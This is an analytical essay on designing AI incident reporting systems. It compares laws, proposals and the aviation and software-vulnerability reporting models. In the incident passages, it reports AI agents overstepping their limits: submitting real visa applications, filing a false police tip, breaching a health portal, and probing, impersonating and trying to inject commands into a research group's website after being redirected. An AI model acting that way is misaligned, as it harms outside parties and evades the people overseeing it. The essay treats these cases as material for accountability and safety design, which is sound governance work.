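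The other proposal would create a central programme for AI incidents and vulnerabilities in the Defense Department. A subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee released it in May 2026 as a draft for the annual defence authorisation act (H.R. 8800). *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, calls the programme the first of its kind. The draft's definition is by far the broadest in the table because it includes harm that an AI system "could foreseeably cause" and any operation outside approved guardrails, so near misses would count. To encourage candour, the draft promises that a good-faith report will not, on its own, lead to adverse action on a contract. Wiley Rein thinks contractors may find that protection weak and expects some to become more hesitant about showing the department unfinished models.

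The alert does not make clear who would be required to report and who could do so voluntarily. The programme will exist only if the final defence act includes it. Congress usually passes that act in December, and the final text is worth checking before designing a civilian system around the same definitions.

### What Washington asked for in October 2026

President Trump created an AI task force at the end of September 2026, after the summer's break-ins. He named it the Super Intelligence Force, using his administration's preferred term for AI. He also signed an accord with the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other developers. The accord endorses outside auditors and safety precautions but is not legally binding.

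On 9 October, the day Anthropic published its report on unintended actions by its models, the task force said that developers must disclose incidents and remedy the harm. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the task force called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. The statement named no penalty or means of enforcement. Companies that want government contracts or goodwill have good reason to comply, but the demand rests more on political pressure than on law.

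The task force held its first formal meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that it has 120 days to answer very hard questions, which takes it to mid-February 2027. At the meeting, the task force put Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, in charge of designing a process for laboratories to report breaches, hacks and other incidents, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The White House had demanded immediate reports six days earlier, before it had asked anyone to design a process for receiving them.

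By November, the task force had advised agencies to limit regulatory liability for cyber incidents for at least twelve months, according to an unnamed official cited in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026). The reason given was that the old standards discouraged companies from sharing information. The advice concerns action by federal agencies, so it would not stop a state or an injured person from suing.

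Three federal agencies, NIST (standards), the NSA (electronic intelligence) and CISA (cybersecurity), published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test advanced agents. It also defines two terms that are useful for designing a reporting system. A control incident occurs when an agent breaches its operator's explicit or implicit rules or safeguards through "significant uninstructed actions", whether or not this affects anyone outside the company. A control near miss is an event in which a control incident was reasonably foreseeable or imminent but did not occur.

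"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action, so the agencies do not count it as a control incident when an agent obeys instructions that a criminal hid in a web page. They also separate control incidents, in which the AI is the source, from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, in which the AI or another system is the target. An agent that hacks a hospital causes both, while one that makes an unauthorised payment or sends an unauthorised message may cause only a control incident.

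The last three practices, on reporting, ask developers to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government, and share information publicly. Earlier ones ask them to keep evidence, open a channel for outsiders to report incidents to them, and set their own severity scores. The agencies list a shared severity scale as future work, so for now each company decides which uninstructed actions are "significant". NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which summarizes a May meeting of more than 400 participants, also defers to later work the sharing of incident information and the division of responsibility between developers, deployers and users.

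### The United Kingdom and Australia

The United Kingdom has no general law that requires AI developers to report incidents. Existing duties cover some cases. Companies must report certain personal data breaches to the privacy regulator within 72 hours, and medical device makers must report serious incidents to the medicines regulator. The AI Security Institute tests leading models, but it relies on developers' cooperation rather than a reporting statute.

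Australia's National AI Plan of December 2025 likewise relied mostly on existing laws. An OpenAI agent later breached the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The company waited a month to tell the government and then wrote to a general public inbox, according to Fischer and Presta. OpenAI apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings before its internal investigation finished. The company was at fault for the delay, but a published address for urgent AI incidents, monitored overnight, would have cost very little and made the delay harder to excuse.

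### Twenty visa applications and one false tip

More details about two cases in Anthropic's October report soon became public, and these cases show what the rules would have required of a developer.

In the visa case, Anthropic told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. According to Hoefer, the practice version failed to load, and the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed one incomplete application in May and nineteen in August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic notified the department on 8 October.

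In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent example tasks and carry them out on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a police site about unsolved murders, and on 18 July the model filled in the site's tip form as if it might know something about a killing. The site's filter marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic found the submission in late September and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model submitted it. The police criticised the delay.

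The next table shows how each rule applies to both cases. Its last column gives the deadline that would have applied if the tip had qualified, assuming that Anthropic found the tip on 30 September, the latest date that fits "late September".

| Rule | Visa applications: report due? | False tip: report due? | Recipient and latest date for the tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | No. The events took place in the US, and neither involved a high-risk system on the EU market | No, for the same reasons | National authority, 15 October |
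| EU, Article 55 | Almost certainly not: no serious harm followed | Almost certainly not | AI Office, 5 October for a cybersecurity breach or 15 October for most other harm |
| California, SB 53 | No | No | Office of Emergency Services, 15 October |
| New York, RAISE Act | No, and not yet in effect | No, and not yet in effect | New state office, 3 October |
| Moran's bill | Possibly, if enacted, depending on Commerce's thresholds | Possibly, on the same condition | Commerce Department, 7 October |
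| Defense Department proposal | No. It covers the department's own AI | No | Not applicable |
| White House demand | Yes, if it had existed at the time | Yes, on the same condition | Federal officials, immediately |
| Voluntary practices | Requested, if the actions were "significant" | Arguably requested | NIST, the NSA and CISA, plus the police as the affected party |

Anthropic notified the authorities even though no binding law required it to report either case as an AI incident. The White House issued its demand the day after the company told the State Department, and the three agencies published their practices a week later.

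The visa case fits the new federal definition fairly well, as Hoefer argues. The operator had confined the model to a practice form, and the model crossed into a live government process. The tip is harder to classify because the model was instructed to perform tasks on random web pages, and it did so. The tip fits the definition only if the operator had implicitly forbidden lying to the police, which is surely true, but two companies could judge this differently.

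A more serious weakness is that the statutory deadlines run from when the developer discovers an incident or concludes that one has occurred. If the tip had met California's definition, Anthropic would have comfortably met the deadline by writing to the state on 7 October, even though the false statement had been in police records since July. Most of the delay came before discovery, when no deadline applied, so a shorter deadline would have saved a few days at most. Better monitoring might have saved two months. So might a way for the police to query a strange submission, though in this case no officer saw it because of the spam filter.

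A required report may also fail to reach the people who need it. Had the tip qualified under SB 53, the report would have gone to an emergency-services office in California rather than to the detectives in Philadelphia who needed it. Of the measures in the table, only the voluntary practices expressly ask a developer to coordinate with affected parties.

### What the rules leave out

**Harm below the legal thresholds can go unreported.** The binding rules focus on death, serious injury and catastrophe, and the EU also covers violations of fundamental rights and serious damage to property. A chatbot that talks a hundred people out of a few thousand dollars each would probably not trigger any of the American laws, and it might not count as "serious" in Europe if each loss is judged separately. The same goes for most break-ins by AI agents. Fischer and Presta add that US computer crime law requires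 proof that someone intentionally gained unauthorised access, which is hard to show when an AI system acted on its own. Such break-ins can therefore escape both the reporting laws and the law that would normally punish them. How far to lower the thresholds is a separate question, because each reduction brings in more trivial reports.

**Reports from users.** California accepts reports from the public, but only about critical safety incidents. In the EU, anyone who suspects a breach of the AI Act may complain to a national authority, but this is more useful to people who know the Act than to people who know only that something went wrong. The voluntary federal practices recommend that developers open channels for affected third parties, but those reports would go to the company, which may decide that the event was not significant. Ordinary users in these places have no official channel where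 they can describe a harm from a general-purpose model and expect an independent person to read it.

No binding AI law in the table has a general duty to report near misses. California's deception clause comes closest, and the EU's voluntary code calls for information on near misses only when they seem connected to a serious incident. Federal officials now have a definition of near misses and channels for receiving reports of them, but the scheme relies on developers to volunteer events that nobody else knows about. The Defense Department proposal would go further, but for a much smaller set of systems.

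From January, a single event could, in principle, require reports to the EU, California, New York and Illinois, while federal guidance asks for notice to three more agencies. None of these rules makes one body responsible for combining the reports. California will publish anonymised summaries and New York a yearly report, but both will cover only events that met the states' high reporting thresholds. In June, Wiley Rein's lawyers wrote that no federal programme comprehensively monitored AI incidents, and the October measures have not yet created one. When a model causes small harms in several jurisdictions, its developer may be the only party able to see a pattern.

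## Decide which events to collect and who must report them

A reporting programme can be used to learn from failures or to hold companies responsible for them, and the two aims require different information. Suppose an AI agent deletes a company's files. Engineers who want to prevent a repeat need to know what permissions the agent had, which safeguard failed and how often something similar had nearly happened before. A regulator who wants to hold someone responsible needs to know whose product it was, how much damage it did and when the developer found out. The developer will be less frank with the engineers if its answers can lead to a fine.

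Wei and Heim find few systems that pursue both accountability and learning, and they suggest running a separate system for each. Some evidence supports each aim. On accountability, they cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that identity theft complaints fell by 10.1% on average when US states made companies report data breaches to the attorney general, possibly because companies became more careful. On learning, the usual example is US aviation's confidential reporting system, which has received more than 2 million voluntary reports since 1975.

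*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) has a much narrower aim. It would create a legal duty to report, but only to counter threats to national security. That keeps the list of events short but leaves out nearly everything a patient or a job applicant would want to report.

### Seven choices, and what nine industries suggest

Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting systems in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe each system in terms of seven choices.

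| Choice | Options | What the nine industries suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Use separate systems if you want both |
| Who submits and who receives reports | Users, victims, outsiders, companies, their employees, governments | Collect from several groups. US aviation has at least eight voluntary programmes for different jobs |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Most systems do not take both safety and rights reports |
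| How far the danger got | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Near misses and harms often go through the same system |
| Enforcement | Mandatory or voluntary | Mandates mostly cover severe harm, and voluntary channels fill the gaps |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Individuals often need protection, while companies under a mandate usually give their names |
| Action afterwards | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Local systems pass on the cases that others can learn from |

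The file-deleting agent illustrates the fourth choice. Its tendency to delete files it shouldn't is a hazard. Connecting the agent to a company's files turns the hazard into a situation. If the agent starts deleting those files and an employee happens to stop it, that is a near miss. Wei and Heim call hazards and situations "issues", not incidents, and note that some issues may need a separate reporting channel because only expert testers can find them.

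The distinction between safety and rights matters more for AI than it did for older technologies. Wei and Heim suggest that reporting systems tend to leave out rights partly because people rather than machines used to commit most rights violations. Software that screens job applicants can now discriminate against thousands of people without injuring anyone. The EU's AI Act covers safety and rights in one definition, but a programme that copies an aviation or medical form will probably have nowhere to record that kind of discrimination.

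### How many near misses there are for each harm

Collecting only harms leaves less to argue about, because somebody can point to an injury or a loss. The main reason to collect near misses is that they are far more common, so a pattern can emerge before anyone gets hurt. Wei and Heim cite a 2016 hospital study by Mansouri and colleagues in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm, 18% did minor or temporary harm and less than 1% did major harm. They also cite a 2001 estimate by Shojania and colleagues that near misses outnumber harmful events by up to 300 to 1.

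These figures are less contradictory than they look. The hospital percentages give between four and five harmless incidents for each harmful one, but more than 80 for each incident that did major harm. They also cover only reported incidents, and staff have less reason to report a mistake that hurt nobody, so the true ratio is probably higher.

The figure of 300 is older than 2001 and very likely comes from Herbert Heinrich, an engineer at an American insurance company. In 1931 he wrote that out of 330 similar workplace accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a major injury. Later safety researchers could not check this, because the records behind it apparently did not survive. In 2000, Barach and Small wrote in the *BMJ* that near misses were 3 to 300 times as common as adverse events, so 300 is the top of a very wide range.

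I would not carry either ratio over to AI.

Software can repeat one mistake thousands of times in a day, and the number of near misses depends heavily on how the programme defines them. If every dangerous request that a chatbot refuses is a near miss, there are millions. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found no widely adopted system for tracking AI near misses, so nobody has the data to calculate the ratio of near misses to harmful incidents.

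The uncertainty directly affects the budget. Suppose a host (the body that receives the reports) expects 500 harmful events a year and spends an hour sorting each report. At the hospital study's ratio, it would also receive about 2,200 near misses and need one or two people to sort the reports. At 300 to 1, it would receive 150,000 near misses and need nearly 90 people.

A narrow definition of a near miss can keep the number down. One workable test counts an event only if luck, an alert person or the last remaining safeguard prevented the harm. An example is an agent that was about to wipe a database when an engineer happened to look at the screen and stopped it. A chatbot's routine refusal would not count, because the safeguard worked as designed and there were others in case it failed.

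Near misses are also useful only if they have something in common with the harms the programme wants to prevent. Wei and Heim cite research in which reducing near misses also reduced harmful events. That link is plausible for agents that exceed their instructions, since the same behaviour can be harmless on one system and disastrous on another. But how often a chatbot gets dates wrong reveals little about whether it would help someone build a weapon.

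### How far the legal duty should reach

Most researchers who have made detailed proposals want some mandatory and some voluntary reporting. They disagree about how much to make mandatory.

Gailmard and colleagues would at first limit their mandatory list to events such as safety-critical failures and security breaches. This would give the host consistent reports and time to build its staff. They cite the FDA's Sentinel Initiative, which began with narrow criteria and expanded as its infrastructure matured. They also cite California's data breach law, which legislators amended several times to cover new kinds of sensitive data, such as biometric identifiers. So that the list can grow, they want legislators to let agencies update the definitions and to require periodic reviews.

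The drawback is that the programme learns little about events outside the list unless people report them voluntarily, and they may not. When US rail regulators copied aviation's voluntary system, only 23 of about 800 railroads took part, according to Wei and Heim. Gailmard and colleagues also concede that a narrow list could direct scarce resources towards more speculative harms, although they say this does not make existing harms such as bias less important.

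Dixon and Frase worry more about gaps in the data. They found that voluntary reporting in healthcare left incidents out and produced data that analysts couldn't compare. They propose a common federal framework with mandatory reporting for organisations, voluntary reporting for events outside the mandate, and an easy channel for the public. Their 2024 paper leaves the exact list of events for later. In a 2025 follow-up, CSET, their research centre at Georgetown University, said a mandatory report should include the type of incident, the severity of the harm, technical data, the people affected and the circumstances. Sidhu and colleagues note that the follow-up counts near misses as incidents. A system like this would produce much more complete data, but many more organisations would have to fill in a fairly demanding form, and somebody would have to keep the classification consistent across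 hospitals, banks and schools.

GovAI focuses on frontier developers and would require them to report near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. A duty limited to released products could have missed the break-ins of summer 2026, which happened during tests. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also includes explicit coverage of near misses among its criteria for assessing official reporting arrangements.

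The Frontier Model Forum objects that broad definitions produce so many reports that the serious ones get lost, and that vague definitions lead each company to report different things. Both problems are real, but they are arguments against a badly written duty more than against any duty at all. Gailmard and colleagues' own survey of American systems lists one for near midair collisions that is mandatory for pilots and air traffic controllers. It works with a specific kind of near miss, which suggests that an AI programme should name the ones it wants. A first list could contain three:

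- an agent tries to get past an access control that nobody asked it to test;
- an agent hides its actions from the people supervising it;
- a safeguard against mass harm stops working, even if nobody takes advantage of it.

The reporting rules need careful wording because companies look for ways to avoid reporting. Wei and Heim describe car manufacturers that responded to unclear rules about safety defects by denying that the defects existed or were related to safety. One later recalled its cars for the problem investigators had identified. Kesari found a similar loophole in data breach laws that exempted encrypted data. Companies did not report thefts of this data even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about breaches fell by 13.1%.

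On present evidence, the most defensible starting point is to require reports of severe harm and a short list of near misses, and to accept voluntary reports of everything else. The evidence for requiring reports is stronger for severe harms than for near misses, so the near-miss list should have a review date. If the list has produced thousands of reports but no useful warnings after two years, the host should shorten it.

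### Put the duty on whoever has the information

Mandatory reporting usually applies to businesses, as Bommasani and colleagues observe. The developer is the obvious candidate for AI because it has the logs and understands the model, but it is often not the first to hear about a harm. In a European Commission poll cited by Wei and Heim, 81% of consumers who reported a product problem told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency. For AI, the company whose app or website uses the model is the equivalent of the shop.

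Automated monitoring does not remove the need for these reports. Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2025 study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

A reporting duty that applied only to developers would not cover firms like Trajectory Labs, a small company that tests AI models and is neither a developer nor an ordinary customer. In October 2026 Trajectory gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, for benchmark answers that did not exist. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) reports that they looked for hidden entry points, impersonated Epoch staff and tried to slip commands into the site's database. Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site, but they realised it was a copy and twice went back to the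 real one. Nobody was harmed, and both organisations published accounts of the incident although no regulator required them to.

Open models, which anyone can download and run, leave a larger gap. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment in which University of Toronto researchers used publicly available models to power a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread. The worm ran on local models, so the models' developer would have no logs to search and might not know that anything had happened. Matias and Zhang argue that open models and agents make independent incident reporting urgent.

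A sensible division would require developers to report what they find in their logs and tests, companies that offer AI products to report severe harms that customers tell them about, and professional testers to report when an agent reaches someone else's system. Users and researchers would report voluntarily. For a worm built on an open model, the programme would have to rely on reports from victims and security researchers, because the attacker would ignore a legal duty to report.

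Some events will be reported more than once, but the additional reports can add details. Wei and Heim cite a study of aircraft striking birds and other wildlife, which found that air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the federal database and added details to another 7% that other sources had already submitted.

### Count faults, occurrences and people separately

Suppose a chatbot starts giving the wrong dose for a common medicine. In one week a million people see the answer, 50 of them fall ill and 12 report it. A reporting system could count this as one incident, 12, 50 or a million. Sidhu and colleagues list this counting question as an open problem, both for a failure that recurs and for harm spread across many people or many separate products.

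Each simple way of counting incidents is misleading. Suppose one fault causes harm a million times and 12 people report it. If the programme counts every occurrence, that fault will dwarf everything else in its statistics. If it counts the fault once, the fault will look no worse than one that deleted a single folder. If it counts reports, the total will mostly reflect how many people filled in the form. The AI Incident Database, which groups reports by event, held 2,813 reports on 547 incidents in September 2023, or about five per incident, according to Dixon and Frase. Grouping prevents a widely covered story from being counted many times, but it doesn't show how many people the incident affected.

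A programme could adopt the following rule:

1. Open one incident record for each fault in each AI system. If the cause is still unknown, group events that show the same behaviour and the same kind of harm, and split the record later if the causes turn out to differ.
2. Within the record, keep separate counts of reports, occurrences, people exposed and people harmed. Mark each number as known or estimated.
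3. Apply severity thresholds to the total harm in the record, not to each occurrence.
4. If the fault returns after a fix, open a new record and link it to the old one.

The chatbot would then have one record listing 12 reports, a million people exposed and an estimated 50 harmed. The 20 visa applications that Hoefer describes would be one incident with 20 occurrences, unless the model submitted the May applications for a different reason than the August ones.

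The third part of the rule stops a company from dividing a large harm into small ones. A hundred losses of $3,000 to the same chatbot scam would be reported as $300,000, which may cross a threshold that no single loss would. A company could also disguise the number of events by bundling many into one report, as some medical device makers did. Separate counts make this harder, especially if the company has to keep the individual logs for inspectors. The rule still requires judgement about which events share a fault, and some groupings will be guesses because developers often can't explain why an AI model gave a particular answer.

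### Four events under three rules

The practical difference between the proposals is easier to see with four events.

- A chatbot tells a man to double the dose of his blood thinner, and he spends three nights in hospital.
- An agent that is supposed to tidy a small firm's files deletes its client records. A backup restores most of them, and the firm loses $40,000.
- Trajectory's agents try to get into Epoch's database and fail.
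- A hiring tool rejects qualified women more often than equally qualified men. It has screened 4,000 applicants, none of whom knows about the pattern.

Under the narrow rule, developers must report deaths, hospital stays and losses above $1 million, and the host accepts no other reports. The tiered rule keeps that duty and adds a channel through which anyone can report voluntarily, much as Gailmard and colleagues propose. Under the broad rule, every organisation that develops, tests or uses AI must report any event that harmed or could have harmed someone.

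| Event | Narrow rule | Tiered rule | Broad rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | Yes, if the developer learns of the hospital stay | Yes, on the same condition; the patient or doctor can also report it | Yes, if anyone connects the illness with the chatbot |
| Deleted files | No | Only if somebody volunteers | Yes |
| Blocked access attempt | No | Only if somebody volunteers | Yes, along with countless trivial attempts |
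| Biased hiring tool | No | Unlikely, because applicants cannot see the pattern | Yes, if the employer or developer tests for bias |

The narrow rule collects at most one of the four. If the same agent deletes a hospital's records six months later, the host will only then learn of the fault, although the small firm could have warned it. Missing the blocked attempt is an even clearer loss, since the website may be easier to break into next time.

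The broad rule can collect all four, but it also collects every wrong answer that somebody might have acted on. If there are 300 near misses for each harm, the report about the man in hospital would be one of about 300 in the queue. Companies that fear a penalty for not reporting will send in everything and spend less time on each report. A host with a small staff may then find the important report no sooner than it would have under the narrow rule.

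The tiered rule avoids most trivial reports but relies on voluntary reporting for three of the four events. Adding the short list of near misses would make reporting the blocked attempt mandatory, if the duty covered testers. Reporting the deleted files would still be voluntary, which is probably acceptable for a loss of that size. The counting rule would make the fault reportable if enough firms suffered the same loss.

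Even under the broad rule, nobody can report that the hiring tool discriminates until someone has compared its results for men and women. A programme meant to cover discrimination therefore needs a separate duty to test for it, with the results going to a regulator that handles employment rights.

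## Choose who receives the reports and how reporters are protected

In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, opened a programme for reporting hazards. It received no reports in six months. Pilots had good reason not to write to the FAA, because it can suspend their licences. The airline pilots' union told the agency that it could not be the recipient, according to *Safety through confidentiality*, an interview by the pilots' association AOPA with a former director of the NASA system that followed. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the job in April 1976 and now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month.

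The choice of host affects how many reports arrive, how frank they are, and what anyone can do about them. Four kinds of organization could host an AI incident reporting system.

| Host | What speaks for it | What it can do with a report | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A regulator, such as the FDA | It has legal powers and knows its industry | Investigate, fine, order a recall | People who fear a penalty don't volunteer anything |
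| A government body without enforcement powers, such as NASA | Reporters trust it more | Analyse, issue warnings, pass reports on | Nobody has to act on its warnings |
| A university or nonprofit under contract, such as CERT/CC | It has specialist staff and works with companies and independent researchers | Coordinate a fix and publish a notice | The sponsor cuts the money or takes the work back |
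| An industry body, such as the Frontier Model Forum | Members understand the technology and may tell each other what they would not tell a government | Warn members and improve their safeguards | Members hide embarrassing faults, and outsiders learn little |

Wei and Heim found that regulators usually receive the reports that companies must file by law, while bodies without enforcement powers mostly run systems meant for learning. They also cite research suggesting that a regulator may avoid asking for reports that would make it look bad.

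Airlines have tried industry-run reporting alongside NASA's system. A committee from the FAA, the airline and the union votes on each report, and if all three accept it, the FAA generally takes no action against the reporter, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. NASA's *ASRS*, a defence of confidential reporting, warns that companies running such programmes may suppress embarrassing information, and that other airlines learn nothing unless the company shares its data.

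AI developers may soon get a similar role. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the director of national intelligence may let them set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. If that organisation also collected incident reports, it would need a duty to pass the serious ones to the government.

### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

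NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) grew out of a warning that did not reach the pilots who needed it. On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots and told the FAA, but according to the former director, the FAA did not know what to do with the information. There was no system for telling the pilots of other airlines.

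Anyone can now send NASA a report online or by post, including pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens next. Two analysts, typically experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, screen each report within five working days. If it describes an urgent hazard, they send an alert without names to whoever can fix it. They combine reports about the same event, select some for closer study and may telephone the reporter with questions. NASA then returns the part of the form with the reporter's name, date-stamped as proof of filing, and keeps no copy. Finally, it destroys the original report.

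ASRS had received over 2.3 million reports by April 2026 and issued more than 8,150 alerts, roughly one for every 280 reports, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). In 2018 a contractor's staff of 28, some part-time, handled the reports and alerts. ASRS had received 94,302 reports the year before, about 3,400 per staff member. The staff can't study every report in depth, and fewer than 20% enter the database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*.

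NASA has no authority to correct problems itself. When pilots complained that light reflected from a solar power plant in the California desert was blinding them, ASRS issued an alert. The complaints also reached the state's energy commission, and the plant's operators eventually repositioned the mirrors. ASRS reports also contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation during take-off and landing.

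The FAA's protection for reporters is narrower than its reputation suggests, because it excludes crimes and accidents. In *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA promises not to seek reports from NASA or use them, or anything derived from them, to punish anyone. But NASA forwards reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to federal accident investigators, with the names still on them, and informs the FAA of both.

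Filing a report also helps if the FAA hears about a violation from someone else. Say a pilot strays into restricted airspace and a controller tells the FAA. The agency can still find that the pilot broke the rules, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the licence if the pilot meets four conditions:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident, and did not show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent;
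- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years;
- the pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they should have noticed it.

These promises cover the FAA's own penalties, so an injured passenger can still sue. The protection was once broader, and in the late 1970s the FAA and the aviation community argued over what the agency's head called "blanket immunity". A new programme should settle its exceptions before it opens, because reporters will see any later narrowing as a broken promise.

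ASRS, which most proposals for a voluntary AI system cite, is weak evidence that a company will admit a mistake when the main threat is a lawsuit. NASA has told federal officials that ASRS reports come from individuals, not businesses, so the system shows that people will admit their own mistakes when someone protects their licences. Wei and Heim also doubt the analogy because AI companies compete on the technical details that a good report would reveal, their products cause harm in many industries at once, and they have almost no unions to help run a scheme. Few railroads joined the railway version of ASRS, and some members that thought it ineffective left.

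ASRS is a better model for AI engineers than for AI companies. An engineer who accidentally gave a test agent working passwords could report it to an outside host without first asking the legal department. But no agency licenses AI engineers, so the system would have to protect them from their employers rather than from a regulator.

### CERT/CC, a university team under contract

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) handles reports of security flaws in software. It is part of the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University that the Defense Department sponsors. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, pays for part of CERT/CC's work.

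Someone who finds a flaw fills in CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* with the product, the version, a technical description and, if possible, a demonstration. The reporter may use a pseudonym. CERT/CC gives the reporter's contact details to the product's maker unless the reporter objects, and it brings the reporter and all the affected companies into one shared online case. CERT/CC keeps the reporter involved until somebody has fixed the flaw, whereas NASA cuts its link to the reporter as soon as it understands the event. CERT/CC's approach is often more useful for AI, since engineers may need to ask the reporter for the exact prompts.

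CERT/CC already accepts reports about AI. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes FLARE-AI, an open-source website where anyone can fill out one form and choose who receives it, including developers, government agencies and incident databases. If a report goes to CERT/CC, its experts and Carnegie Mellon's AI security team review it. They can then contact every company whose product shares the weakness, give the flaw a public identification number and publish a notice. A user who reported the flaw to only one developer would probably not have reached the others.

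This process suits someone reporting a trick that defeats a model's safeguards much better than it suits a patient who followed a model's bad advice. The patient has no flaw to demonstrate and may not know which version of the model they used. CERT/CC also can't force a company to fix anything.

The contract is another weakness. In 2026 CISA announced its own reporting platform, VINCE-NT, to launch on 17 September. From 17 November anyone who wants CISA to act must report there, and CISA will manage its own cases directly. CERT/CC's portal stays open, but reporters have to know which one they need. The main public list of software flaws also depends on one funder. The nonprofit MITRE runs it and CISA is the sole sponsor, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*. A government that hires a university to host AI reports should write into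 the contract who keeps the data if the contract ends, and whether confidentiality promises bind the next host.

### A hub at NIST, or the regulators that already exist

Two related proposals would have NIST, the federal standards agency, receive the reports. Croxton and colleagues wrote one for the Federation of American Scientists. Robusto, one of those colleagues, wrote the other, *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Companies, researchers, whistleblowers and people harmed by AI could report to a voluntary hub, which Croxton and colleagues expected to cost $10 million to $25 million a year. The form would accept a lot of detail but require little, and reporters could keep their names from everyone except the hub's staff.

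The case for NIST is that, like NASA, it doesn't regulate the people who would report to it. It also has experience running a national database of software flaws. Croxton and colleagues considered CISA but saw no reason to believe it had the expertise to deal with discrimination or chemical and biological weapons. Robusto wants Congress to create the hub by law so that its promises of confidentiality are binding.

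The alternative is to send reports to existing regulators where possible, as Gailmard and colleagues prefer. Those regulators can order a recall, which NIST cannot. But Gailmard and colleagues also note that the FDA and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) are short of staff and money, and so is NIST. A single regulator would also struggle to spot a fault that affects several industries.

The two approaches are compatible. Wei and Heim describe the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which gives the public one contact point and forwards reports of ecological damage to the environmental regulator and reports of train accidents to the rail regulator. An AI hub could route reports the same way and keep a copy of each to look for shared faults. The next table shows one way to divide the work.

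| Event | Who should receive the report first | Who else should hear about it |
|---|---|---|
| An AI medical device gives a wrong dose and a patient goes to hospital | The FDA | The hub |
| A general-purpose chatbot gives the same advice | The hub | The FDA and the chatbot's developer |
| A driver-assistance system causes a crash | The road safety regulator | The hub |
| A hiring tool rejects qualified women | The employment rights regulator | The hub |
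| An agent breaks into another organisation's computers | The victim and CISA, immediately | The hub |
| One trick defeats the safeguards of several models | CERT/CC | Every affected developer, then the public after a fix |
| An engineer stops an agent just before it deletes a database | The hub | Other developers, without the company's name |

Companies would report the severe harms on the mandatory list to a regulator under their own names. If no regulator covers the product, the hub would take the report and forward it to whichever agency has some power to act. Voluntary reports of near misses would stay at the hub, and other agencies would see only a version without the company's name.

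Croxton and colleagues are vague on this last point. They would let the hub share incidents with the FTC and the Justice Department, and say it should take steps to minimise retribution against organisations that came forward, but they don't specify the steps. A company's lawyer would want to know what they are before approving a report.

The federal arrangements of autumn 2026 are even further from NASA's model. According to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026), the White House task force that demanded incident reports has no statutory authority. It therefore can't create a legal protection on its own. The Pentagon official designing its reporting process, Emil Michael, has vowed to use measures such as export controls against AI companies that don't cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export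 Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. One of the task force's leaders also chairs the FTC.

### The FTC asks for the documents

On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. Each was more than 50 pages long and demanded documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The agency uses such demands to gather evidence before possible litigation. Five days before the subpoenas, the task force co-chaired by FTC chair Andrew Ferguson had told all AI developers to disclose incidents immediately.

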